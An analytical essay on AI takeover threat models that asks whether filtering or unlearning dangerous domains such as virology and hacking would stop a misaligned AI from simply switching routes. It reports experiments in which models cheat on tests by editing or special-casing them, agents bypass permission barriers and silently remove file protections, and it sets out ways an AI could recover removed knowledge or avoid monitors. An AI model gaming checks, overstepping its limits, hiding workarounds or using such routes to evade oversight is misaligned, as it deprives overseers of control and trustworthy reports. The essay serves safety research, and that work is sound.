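In all four stories, the AI has human help and control over machines, which match the two RAND requirements that carry over to takeover. In two of them it also uses a biological or chemical weapon, but only late. By the time the alliance in *AI 2027* releases its pathogens, it already has factories, drones and the trust of governments. If developers had removed its virology capability, it would have needed a different last step, but those advantages would have put it in a very good position to find one.

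The four stories are not independent evidence, because their authors read and borrow from one another. Two of the stories are openly retellings, and Bostrom's ending, with its secret weapon and sudden death, closely resembles the one in *AI 2027*. Steps may also recur because they are easy to write about.

A detailed story is not evidence that its events are likely. In *Resources for Part II* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that their story is not a prediction, since any particular path becomes improbable after a few plausible choices. If a story had ten independent details and each was 80% likely, the chance that all ten were right would be about 11%. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the path because many paths lead to it, but the stories cannot prove this.

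### Routes in combination

An AI may fail at each route on its own and still succeed by combining them. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that leading developers typically assess weapons, hacking and loss of control as separate risks. Chin's scheme classes biological weapons as misuse by humans, so an AI that used a pathogen for its own ends would fall between two categories. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* warns more generally that AI is changing how such risks interact.

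Suppose a biological attack has three stages. The AI has a 0.5 chance of planning it, a 0.1 chance of gaining access to a laboratory and a 0.5 chance of completing the rest, which makes 0.025 overall. Now suppose the AI can also hack into a laboratory's computers, which raises its chance of gaining access to 0.4. The overall chance becomes 0.10, four times as high. Separate tests of its ability to plan the attack and its ability to hack would not measure what it could do with both.

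Removing virology would still help in this example. If it cut the chance of success at the first stage from 0.5 to 0.05, the overall chance would fall to 0.01, because the AI must succeed at every stage. This would not hold if the AI could use one skill to make up for lacking another, for instance by stealing the missing knowledge from the laboratory it has hacked.

Defences can fail in combination too. Buterin says that his protections against disease work only if local authorities outside the AI's control run them, the AI cannot hack them all, and it has not persuaded people that they are unnecessary. An AI could therefore reopen the biological route by hacking or persuasion. Attacks can also be combined. The RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, says that a pathogen would not have to be as deadly if nuclear strikes on the survivors followed. RAND has separately warned that millions of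 robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, so hacking could also give the AI a physical workforce.

Each extra step also gives a plan another chance to go wrong or attract attention, so many combinations would be worse than the simple route. But some skills are useful in far more combinations than others. In the earlier table of routes, hacking and persuasion could each help with all four other routes, while biology could help with none. Removing an AI's hacking skills would therefore weaken more of its plans than removing its virology skills, even if the cyber route alone were no more dangerous than the biological one.

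### Chokepoints in the world and in the model

Some shared steps depend on things outside the model, such as dangerous materials, laboratories and computing power. Governments already control the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons, and they could track advanced AI chips in a similar way. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the strongest greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. These measures would also work against human attackers, and they do not require knowing an AI's goals or which subjects it has learned.

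They depend on inspectors and computers that an AI might deceive or hack. Buterin prefers to make the world harder to damage, for example with air filters and secure software, partly because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack people. Kokotajlo replies that such protection is not always practical. For example, societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they cannot give everyone body armour. Chip controls also have a gap, because an AI inside a large developer would already be running on thousands of chips that the developer owns legally.

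Other shared steps depend on the AI's general skills. Any takeover would take planning, and most would involve writing code and dealing with people. Removing these skills would do far more to prevent a takeover than removing knowledge of virology, because the AI would need them on whichever route it tried next. But customers pay for these skills, and few companies would want to buy a model that could not plan a week's work or write a program, even though it would be safer.

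RAND's four requirements pose the same difficulty because none is a narrow body of knowledge, like virology, that developers could try to filter out while leaving the rest of the model much as it was. The aim of causing extinction is a motive, so removing knowledge would not remove it. Control of physical systems and survival without people depend largely on how much of the world people have automated. Persuasion is an ability of the model, but it draws on the same language skill that makes a chatbot useful.

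But developers do not have to give every system every general skill. Carlsmith suggests using systems that are specialised or do not act as agents for much of the work of making AI safe, and he sees control over their capabilities as essential. A model that only checks proofs or predicts protein shapes does not need to plan long projects or negotiate with people, so its developers could leave out these shared skills as well as the dangerous domains.

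## Which domains can be removed, and can the AI get them back?

Fabien Roger argues in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* that removing knowledge from an AI could make takeover harder. An AI that knew nothing about biology could hardly threaten people with a bioweapon. If 90% of the software flaws an AI "knew" were fake, it would have trouble hacking its way out of a data centre, because trying a fake one would probably get it caught. If it needed two real flaws and had to pick at random, it would have about a 1% chance of picking two real ones.

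Roger divides dangerous knowledge by how hard it would be for an AI to rediscover. Biology, especially virology, is very hard to rediscover, and so are most facts about the AI's own situation, such as who runs the company that built it. An AI can't deduce the result of an experiment or the name of a manager just by thinking. Roger expects removing this knowledge to help against early powerful AIs, even ones that could reason well without writing their thoughts down.

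An AI could probably work out other knowledge given enough time, such as common types of software flaw, persuasion strategies, and the reasons a misaligned AI might have for hiding its aims. Roger would remove this knowledge too, as long as people did at least basic monitoring of the AI's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. An AI that had to reinvent a persuasion strategy step by step might do so where a monitor could read it. This part of his case is weaker because it fails if the AI can do the same reasoning unseen.

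Roger also concedes that removal can't stop a model from using permitted knowledge for a forbidden purpose, so a model that helps students with hacking exercises could also help criminals. It also can't stop a model from rediscovering removed knowledge or learning it from a document it is reading. This second problem grows as AIs become more capable, and Roger does not expect removal to lower the risk from a radically superintelligent AI. He hopes it will help us get through a period when AIs are already dangerous but cannot yet recover the knowledge they have lost.

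### Testing whether the knowledge has gone

When Roger wrote, developers had no reliable way to remove knowledge from a trained model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a strict standard for removal. Suppose a model has to forget whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has worked, nobody should be able to tell from the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which answer it was originally taught. In symbols,

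I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the weights before unlearning, U is the unlearning method, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger tested it by retraining. They took sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of major events, and made the model Llama 3 8B unlearn them. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Knowing the year of one event does not reveal the year of another, so retraining should not have helped a model that had lost the 157 facts. But with every unlearning method they tried, the model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy it would have had without unlearning, so most of the knowledge was still there and the model had only stopped using it.

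A reader of Roger's essay suggested that the test might be too harsh, because removing everything about Harry Potter from a model might leave a "Harry Potter-shaped hole" that a little retraining could fill. Roger replied that a misaligned model might also notice the hole and work out what belonged in it. That seems right, since safety depends on whether the AI can get the knowledge back, however it is stored.

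Roger suggested some better approaches, including filtering data and teaching the model false facts. O'Brien and colleagues later tried teaching false facts on a larger scale. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite more than 24,000 biology documents to include errors, then mixed them into a model's training data. This did no better than filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often improved the models' scores on questions about dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents familiarised the models with the subject, which helped them guess, and that the errors were too inconsistent to teach a coherent false belief. So we can still only hope to make an AI that can't tell real software flaws from fake ones.

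### What filtering has achieved

Filtering the training data has worked better. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 550 billion tokens of text. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. On a version of the test that made it hard to guess from the list of answers, the filtered models scored no better than chance on dangerous biology, and filtering did not measurably weaken their other abilities.

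O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered subjects. The models still resisted relearning it over 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid a safeguard that the researchers had added after training.

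The filtered models could still use information they were given to read. O'Brien and colleagues asked a filtered model 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and it answered well when it could read the relevant summary. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and let it read the summaries.

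Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a medium-sized model on the rest. Its accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. Scores on other subjects did not drop significantly, but stricter filters mainly damaged the model's knowledge of harmless chemistry and biology.

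The model had scored less than 9 points above chance to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that knew the subject well. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether retraining would bring the knowledge back. The classifier that best spotted dangerous documents in a test made the results slightly worse when they added it to the filter. A developer therefore can't judge a filter by its test score alone, and has to train a model on the filtered data to see how well the filter works.

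Neil Rathi and Alec Radford report much larger effects in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and tried to keep biology. When they filtered individual medical words and phrases out of the training data, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, became as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. The model filtered by words and phrases also scored about as well as chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and it got slightly worse at biology.

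The penalty grew with the size of the model, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip past the filter. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from occasional quotations in its English training documents. The filter also became much less effective when Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled a small share of the words. They could make up for a poor classifier by removing far more text, but this made the models worse at everything.

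### Removable experts

Filtering requires developers to train a new model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. Many recent models are divided into small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Jin and colleagues added eight experts to every layer that has them, copying those that were used much more often for dangerous text than for ordinary text. They then trained the model so that dangerous text changed only the new experts and ordinary text changed only the old ones, although both changed the router. They then deleted the new experts and used a light form of unlearning to clean up the dangerous knowledge that remained.

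The table shows the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity, where guessing would score 25%. The last two columns show their accuracy after Jin and colleagues trained them further on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions.

| Subject and model | Original | Experts deleted | Trained further, then experts deleted | Experts deleted, then trained further |
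|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 63.0% |
| Biology, Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 64.6% |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 55.7% |
| Cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 | 57.6% | 28.2% | 27.3% | 35.9% |
| Cybersecurity, Intern-S2 | 58.9% | 26.3% | 29.8% | 35.9% |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma 4 | 50.8% | 29.4% | 34.0% | 35.7% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the fourth column, where their method beats every usable alternative. A standard unlearning method lowered Qwen3.5's biology score to 44.1%, but the same further training raised it back to 78.3%. For the fourth column, the new experts stayed in place during the further training and absorbed whatever the model relearned about the dangerous subject. The developer then deleted them.

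The last column corresponds to someone who downloads the finished model and trains it further. About half or more of the lost biology came back, even though Jin and colleagues had left the life sciences out of the training data. They did not test deliberate retraining on dangerous text, which would presumably restore more. The method therefore looks more useful to a developer that keeps control of its model than to one that gives the model away. A developer worried about its own AI usually has that control, unless the AI can arrange to be retrained.

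### Which routes separate best

Filtering worked much better for O'Brien and colleagues than it has in attempts to make models less toxic by removing toxic text. They think it suits precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness, which don't require knowing any particular fact. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge, which can be fairly localised, from capabilities, which combine many pieces of knowledge.

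By this standard, biology is the easiest of the five routes to separate, because much of what makes it dangerous is specialised knowledge that few customers need. Hacking is harder, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that rebuilds an attack from basic programming concepts. They also point out that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws may fail to avoid them in the software it writes.

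The other three routes depend even more on ordinary abilities. Advertisements, speeches, novels and job applications all contain persuasion, so filtering it out would mean discarding an enormous amount of text. Removing a list of manipulation techniques would not stop an AI from persuading people by writing more than a human can, as AIs did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. An AI that can negotiate with suppliers for its owner can also negotiate for itself. Recruiting human helpers takes little more than writing messages, giving clear instructions and arranging payment.

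| Route, easiest to separate first | What developers might remove | What they would want to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Virology and other specialised knowledge of pathogens | General biology and medicine |
| Cyber | Known flaws and methods of attack | Programming, testing and repairing software |
| Economic | Methods of fraud | Accounting, pricing, negotiation and paid work in general |
| Persuasion | Known techniques of manipulation | Clear writing, factual knowledge and understanding of people |
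| Human helpers | Very little | Everyday communication and management |

Only the top of this ranking has experimental support, because the experiments removed biology, medicine, weapons and cybersecurity, but never persuasion or commerce. Jin and colleagues' results seem to contradict the ranking's order of biology and cybersecurity. Removing cybersecurity lowered their models' scores on a broad test of general knowledge by 1 to 2 points, while removing biology lowered them by 4 to 6. The removal of cybersecurity also held up better.

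But multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity mostly test facts, and a hacker also has to read code and work out what is wrong with it. Jin and colleagues' tests of general ability did not include programming, so they could not have detected the most likely side effect, a loss of programming ability. One small hint of side effects is that Gemma 4's score on school mathematics problems fell from 71.4% to 53.6% after cybersecurity was removed, though further training reversed nearly all of that drop and the other two models lost only about 3 points. The results are good evidence that developers can remove facts about hacking, but weak evidence that they can remove the ability to hack without also making the model a worse programmer.

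Removal therefore works best on one route and does little to the routes an AI would probably use instead. Suppose an AI has a 0.10 chance of success with a biological attack, 0.08 with hacking and 0.05 with persuasion. Removing as much of each domain as possible without ruining the model lowers these chances by 90%, 30% and 5%, to 0.01, 0.056 and about 0.048. The AI then chooses hacking, and the residual share is 0.056/0.10, or 0.56.

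If the virology filter had lowered the AI's chance of success through biology by only 50%, the AI would still have chosen hacking, and the risk would have been the same. Once the biological route is less likely to succeed than the next one, better virology filters don't further reduce the risk from an AI that can switch. Even a modest improvement in removing hacking would help more. But most of the experiments have been on biology, where removal is easiest. A better virology filter would still protect people against a terrorist who had no other route.

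### How an AI could get the knowledge back

Developers can remove virology most cleanly, but the AI may not stay ignorant of it. One way to recover the knowledge is to combine harmless facts. A model that has forgotten who someone's grandmother is can work it out if it still knows who the person's parents are and who their parents are. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this with family relationships. Making a single fact impossible to deduce could require removing more than ten facts. None of the four unlearning methods tested on four models removed most of the necessary facts while keeping most of the others.

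Family relationships follow simple rules, so they are probably easier to reconstruct than virology, where researchers often need experiments to find the answer. Hacking is more like family relationships, because an AI with a computer can reason about a program, run it to check its reasoning, and learn from its mistakes. It would need a laboratory to practise virology this way.

The AI might instead switch to another method in the same domain. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that, after unlearning, makes a harmful substance from other materials. They warn that the new method might be harder to detect, though they cite no experiment in which this happened. A test that covered only the original method would miss the new one. Developers can guard against this by removing a whole field instead of a few recipes, but the model would also lose more harmless chemistry.

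Looking things up is usually easier than working them out. O'Brien and colleagues think a search tool adds limited risk of human misuse, because a person who can search through a model could also search without one. That argument doesn't apply to a misaligned AI, which would be searching for itself. But the experiment in which filtered models read the summaries probably overstates how much searching helps, because the researchers gave the model the right text and asked about something the text stated plainly. In a real project, the AI would have to find the relevant papers, notice which ones were wrong, and combine them, with little background knowledge to guide it.

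Retraining would give the AI that background. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, the full 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which is very little computing power for an AI company. They say that 300 million tokens is not a very large amount, and that someone who could run 100 steps could almost certainly run more. Good data may be harder to get. The text for this retraining came from the benchmark and datasets that Li and colleagues built, which cost more than $200,000 to make. A misaligned AI could save money by collecting published papers itself, but it would still need access to its own weights and to chips that nobody was watching closely.

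The AI might find it simpler to ask another AI for the missing knowledge. A competitor may not have filtered its model, and the AI could run a freely downloadable model on rented computers. The developer may also have a suitable model. Jin and colleagues intend developers to keep the full version for authorised users, and Rathi and Radford suggest something similar. Roger would also let AIs that work on computer security keep their knowledge of software flaws. These exceptions are reasonable, since defenders need the knowledge too, but they mean that an AI without the knowledge might be running in the same company as one that has it. The second AI could refuse to help, but a jailbreak might get past its refusal training.

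The AI could also hire a human expert, but the expert might report it. The biological route would require someone with laboratory skills anyway. A trained virologist could both supply the missing knowledge and do the lab work, so losing virology might hinder the AI less than it seems. The loss would hinder it more if it had planned to direct several less skilled people who each saw only a small part of the work. Without its own knowledge, the AI could not divide up the work or check the results, and it would have to trust someone who understood the whole plan.

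### When recovery is slow or visible

Removing knowledge can be useful even if the AI could eventually recover all of it, as long as people have a good chance of noticing the recovery. Rathi and Radford argue that an advanced model that lacks a subject would have to reason about it at length, which would give monitoring systems much more to go on than a short answer from memory. Monitoring should also help against retraining, which uses chips that somebody manages, and against hiring an expert, which takes time and involves a person who could tell others. These three ways of recovering knowledge matter less if the AI's developers watch its reasoning and control its computers.

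Looking things up and asking another AI are harder to guard against. Both are quick and resemble ordinary work, since a model that helps scientists will often search for biology papers. A developer could block searches on certain subjects, or use circuit breaking so that the model can't use what it finds. A company whose model the AI consulted might notice suspicious questions, but if the AI ran a downloaded model on computers it controlled, no outside company would see the conversation.

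Removing more of a domain also makes recovery easier to detect, because the AI has more to look up. Suppose each search has an independent 1% chance of alerting someone. An AI that had lost only a few details and needed 20 searches would go undetected about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), compared with about 13% for one that had lost the whole field and needed 200. A thorough filter could therefore be worth having even if all the missing information is publicly available.

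Whether the AI would try to recover a removed domain depends on its other options. Suppose a biological attack had a 0.10 chance of success before the AI's virology knowledge was removed. If the AI has a 60% chance of recovering that knowledge unnoticed, and being caught would end the attempt, the attack now has a 0.06 chance. If hacking had a 0.08 chance of success, the AI would hack instead, and blocking its searches for virology papers would make no difference. But if its next best option had only a 0.01 chance, it would try to recover the virology, and the removal would have lowered the risk from 0.10 to only 0.06, instead of to 0.01. Preventing recovery therefore matters most when the AI has no good substitute, which is also when removing the domain could reduce the risk most.

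## What has happened when AI systems and people lost a preferred method?

No published experiment appears to have tested route substitution directly, by removing a domain from an AI model and giving it a goal that several domains could serve. The closest AI evidence comes from programming tasks, where researchers blocked one way of cheating and checked whether models found another. Evidence about people goes back further, because governments have spent decades blocking particular crimes and counting what offenders did next. Substitution in these cases ranges from nearly complete to undetectable.

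### What a direct test would look like

The experiment closest in form to a direct test used a simulated robot. *EvoTER* (2026) describes an AI agent that controls the robot with several groups of tools. The researchers removed one group at a time and let the agent replan with the rest. With all its tools, the agent succeeded in 92% of attempts at ten tasks. Its success rate fell to 50% without its perception tools, 40% without its planning tools, and 28% without the model that turns images and instructions into movements.

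The agent kept between 30% and 54% of its original success rate. But the tools did different jobs within each task, so losing one was more like losing a step that several methods share than losing one of those methods. The researchers had also frozen the agent's library of skills, so it could not learn a new way of working during the test.

A direct test would also have to define what counts as a successful removal. *When Cooperation Must Change* (2026), which is about teams of AI agents that have learned an unwanted strategy, sets two conditions. The agents must rarely use the strategy, even in the setting most likely to bring it out, and they must stay nearly as good at their other work:

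max over settings c of Pr(agents use the strategy in c) ≤ ε

J(after) ≥ J(before) − δ

Here J is performance on the other work, and ε and δ are small numbers that the developer chooses. A test of route substitution needs a third measurement, which is how often the agents still reach the goal that the lost strategy served.

Researchers could get that measurement with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous domains. Suppose a model plays an employee of a simulated company and needs to get a locked file released. It can solve a chemistry puzzle that unlocks the file, find a flaw planted in a toy program, persuade a simulated manager, or earn enough play money to buy access. The researchers measure how often the model succeeds by each route when the other three are closed. They then train a second version on data with all chemistry removed, much as O'Brien and colleagues filtered out dangerous biology,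 and run it with every route open.

Suppose the original model succeeds 60% of the time by chemistry, 50% by finding the flaw, 20% by persuasion and 5% by earning money. If the filtered model gets one attempt and switches perfectly, it should succeed about 50% of the time, a residual share of 0.83. If it succeeds only 40% of the time, the ten-point shortfall is due to imperfect switching. It might have wasted time on chemistry it could no longer do, or tried persuasion instead of looking for the flaw. With 400 runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 points, so a ten-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance.

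The experiment would need comparison groups. Researchers could filter an unrelated subject, such as music history, out of one version of the model to check whether filtering simply makes it worse at everything. Another version could keep its knowledge of chemistry but be told not to use it, which would show whether removal works better than a rule. Running the filtered model with and without a search tool would help separate substitution from recovery. Repeating everything with larger models would show whether switching gets easier as models become more capable. Because the researchers would supply the goal, the experiment would show how much losing a domain holds an AI back, but not whether an AI would seek power.

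### Closing off ways to cheat

A programming model cheats when its code passes the tests without doing the job the tests are meant to check. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a model on programming problems whose tests had three known weaknesses. The training rewarded the model for passing the tests. It gradually learned to cheat, and the share of answers in which it cheated rose toward a ceiling of about 65%.

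When the model was cheating about 40% of the time, Beigi and colleagues made copies of it and kept training them. In three of the copies, they repaired two of the three weaknesses, leaving a different one open in each, and did not tell the copies about the change. After 60 more training steps, these copies were cheating through the remaining weakness 61%, 54% and 49% of the time, which is 75% to 94% of the ceiling rate.

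The researchers rewarded another copy only for correct solutions. Its cheating fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. But when the researchers brought back the original flawed tests, it returned to regular cheating in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Training against cheating in general had worked on every method at once, although the model evidently kept the ability to cheat.

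That experiment had only a few weaknesses, and the researchers knew all of them. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, came closer to Arbital's story of programmers who keep adding patches. They simulated systems of rules, such as those for airline tickets and drug patents, and rewarded a model for scoring well under them. Each time the model found a loophole, they patched it, and any later plan that violated a patch earned no reward.

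In five of these settings, Liu and colleagues continued for 100 rounds. The model kept finding loopholes to the end, but in most of the settings the highest scores came early, so the substitutes were generally worth less than the first loopholes. Some substitutes were old tricks in new wording that satisfied the latest patch. In other settings, where the researchers had planted the loopholes, the model ran out of new ones sooner, presumably because there were fewer to find.

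With further training, the model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that real regulators later closed, compared with 43% for a version that saw its own growing list of patches but got no further training. Making the penalties in the scoring rules up to 20 times as large delayed the first discovery but had little effect on the total number found. All of this took place in a simulation run by another AI model, so it is fairly good evidence about how models search for loopholes but weak evidence that the loopholes would work on a real regulator.

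In both experiments, training had taught the models to look for gaps. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) instead tested models as their developers had released them. They altered programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. They prompted the models to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the larger software tasks when one test had a wrong answer, and on 54% when the tests contradicted each other.

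Zhong and colleagues found four kinds of cheating. A model could edit the tests, create a value that counted as equal to anything, vary its answers according to how many times a test had called its code, or write special answers for the cases in the tests. They then restricted access to the tests. The rates in the table are for tasks whose tests contradicted each other.

| Access to the tests | Ways of cheating left | Effect on cheating | Effect on ordinary work |
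|---|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | All four | GPT-5 cheats 54% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 50% | None (the usual setting) |
| Read only | All except editing the tests | Falls most for models that mainly edit tests | Little |
| No access | Almost none | Falls to near zero | Models do worse |

Making the tests read-only worked especially well on Claude Opus 4.1. Claude models did more than 79% of their cheating by editing tests, whereas GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, used each of the four methods at least 14% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 could presumably have written special answers instead, since that is easy for a good programmer. A model can therefore leave an available substitute unused, at least when it has no strong reason to use it.

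Hiding the tests stopped nearly all cheating because almost every method of cheating depended on seeing the tests' expected results. However, honest programmers use tests too, so the models also got worse at ordinary tasks. Developers would face the same difficulty if they removed planning or writing from a general model.

The easiest remedy was to let models flag a task for a person and stop. With that option, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The wording of the instructions also mattered. On a set of contest problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest.

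### When a rejected cheat stays in view

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether rejecting a bad method discourages an AI from using it. The study ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running a single OpenAI model. Each agent got a programming problem from ImpossibleBench with one faulty test, and instructions that forbade cheating. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

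In one experiment, Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission, and it caught 171 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the team's records still cheated, nearly always after seeing the label "rejected". In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater cut cheating from 96% to 68%.

The reviewer blocked the reward for one piece of work but left the method visible. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, so the rejected cheat may have been the only passing code an agent had seen. Agents were also more likely to cheat after seeing honest work fail. When the record showed six honest teammates whose code had failed, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. These agents were replacing a failing honest method with a forbidden one that worked.

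Warnings from other agents worked better when they came early. When the record contained a cheat that nobody had yet accepted or rejected, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It had the same opportunity as the other models and was probably capable of taking it, so the difference most likely lies in its training. This is encouraging about its motives, but it is not evidence about capability removal, because nobody had removed any of its capabilities.

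### Agents that meet a barrier

An agent may also meet a barrier it cannot honestly get past. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (*Knowing When to Stop*, 2026) gave coding agents repair tasks and then broke something in the working environment, for example by making the files impossible to change. They ran eight model setups 19,371 times, with up to 80 steps per run. When only a person could remove the barrier, the agents had nearly always seen enough evidence to know this, typically after seven or eight steps.

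Without a tool for asking a person for help, 34% of the agents kept going until they ran out of steps, and 3.9% tried a forbidden workaround, such as seeking access they did not have or disabling the tests. Every workaround attempt that the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. With the tool, the shares fell to 6.7% and 0.7%. Chen and colleagues blame training that rewards agents for completing tasks, and think it also contributed to incidents such as the escape that OpenAI disclosed in July.

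A blocked agent may keep trying the same method instead of switching to another. *Permission Denied* (2026) reports that 675 of 2,051 trials under strict security limits included at least one blocked action. Agents blocked from network access were refused 10.5 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for agents that lacked the necessary privileges. Many of these refusals probably came from retries, though the count does not distinguish repeated attempts at one connection from attempts at different ones.

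Agents also vary in what they tell the user. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes an agent that came across a protected file during a large rewrite, removed the protection without permission, made its change and never mentioned it. Another agent stopped at a similar barrier and told the user. The first agent's silence makes its workaround more worrying, because people cannot correct a substitution they do not know about.

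### From cheating to power-seeking

Cheating on programming tasks is weak evidence about how an AI would seek power. Somebody else set the goal, and some of the models may have thought the user wanted them to pass the tests. Failure had almost no consequences for them, whereas an AI that failed to take over might expect people to shut it down or retrain it. An AI willing to write a special answer for a faulty test might be unwilling to harm anyone.

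The experiments also covered a narrow range of methods. A model that switches from editing a test to writing a special answer is still programming, so it needs no skills from another field. The results support Arbital's prediction that an AI whose plan is blocked will try a similar one, but they do not show that a model without knowledge of virology would do well at hacking or persuasion. They might also understate the problem, since the agents had short tasks and few tools, and a more capable AI with months to prepare could explore far more alternatives.

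Evidence about people has the opposite strengths. It includes cases where people with a lot to lose actually switched between quite different methods, but human minds may be a poor guide to how an AI would behave.

### Terrorists after the metal detectors

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly figures on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that hijackings then fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges rose. When governments fortified their embassies, sieges fell and, in the long run, assassinations rose. Assassins do not need to get inside an embassy, so stronger walls would have done little to stop them.

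Other attacks may have almost fully replaced hijackings. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that Enders found a one-for-one switch from hijackings to other attacks that were complicated to organise, such as kidnappings. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime policies, summarises a research review that linked tighter airport security to about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time, but found no statistically significant effect on all attacks combined. The total might still have changed somewhat, because such studies can easily miss a modest effect.

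Attack counts also leave out how severe the attacks were. A hijacker endangers a whole planeload of people, whereas a kidnapper may take only one, so replacing each hijacking with a kidnapping could still have saved lives. Fortifying embassies might have led to more deaths if attackers switched to deadlier methods, because many sieges end with the hostages alive. Bier and Gutfraind warned about this kind of harmful switch.

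The metal detectors also reduced incidents involving diplomats, so not every other method became more common. Enders and Sandler concluded that some kinds of attack are complements, which rise and fall together, while others are substitutes. An AI's cyber and economic routes could also be complements if it relied on hacking to get money.

Physical barriers seem to have worked better than threats. *Testing a rational choice model* also found that metal detectors and police at checkpoints made new hijackings less likely. Enders and Sandler found no noticeable long-term effect from the Reagan administration's "get tough" policy, which included two new laws in 1984 and an air raid on Libya in 1986. *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990) found no discernible effect from international agreements either. The barriers changed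 what terrorists did mostly by diverting them to other attacks.

### Ordinary crime

Ordinary criminals switch much less often. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder, for example by improving locks or lighting. They looked for displacement, where offenders switch to another place, time, target, method or type of crime, and for the opposite effect, where crime also falls in areas or offences the project did not target. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, gives their results. Many evaluations checked for several kinds of change, so there are more observations than projects.

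| What might change | Observations | Displacement | Spread of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement and a spread of benefits look equally common overall, mainly because nearly half the observations concern place. Among the rest, displacement appears in 28% of observations and a spread of benefits in 17%. An AI switching from biology to hacking is more like a criminal changing the method or type of crime than one moving to another street. For changes of method or type of crime, displacement was more common than a spread of benefits, but it still appeared in only about a quarter of observations.

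These percentages measure how often researchers saw signs of displacement, not how much crime moved, so a figure of 26% does not mean a residual share of 0.26. Two reviewers judged whether each result was "consistent with" displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises treating the numbers as a general guide. A smaller set of 13 studies allowed a comparison of amounts, which showed that when crime moved to another place, the increase there was usually smaller than the original reduction.

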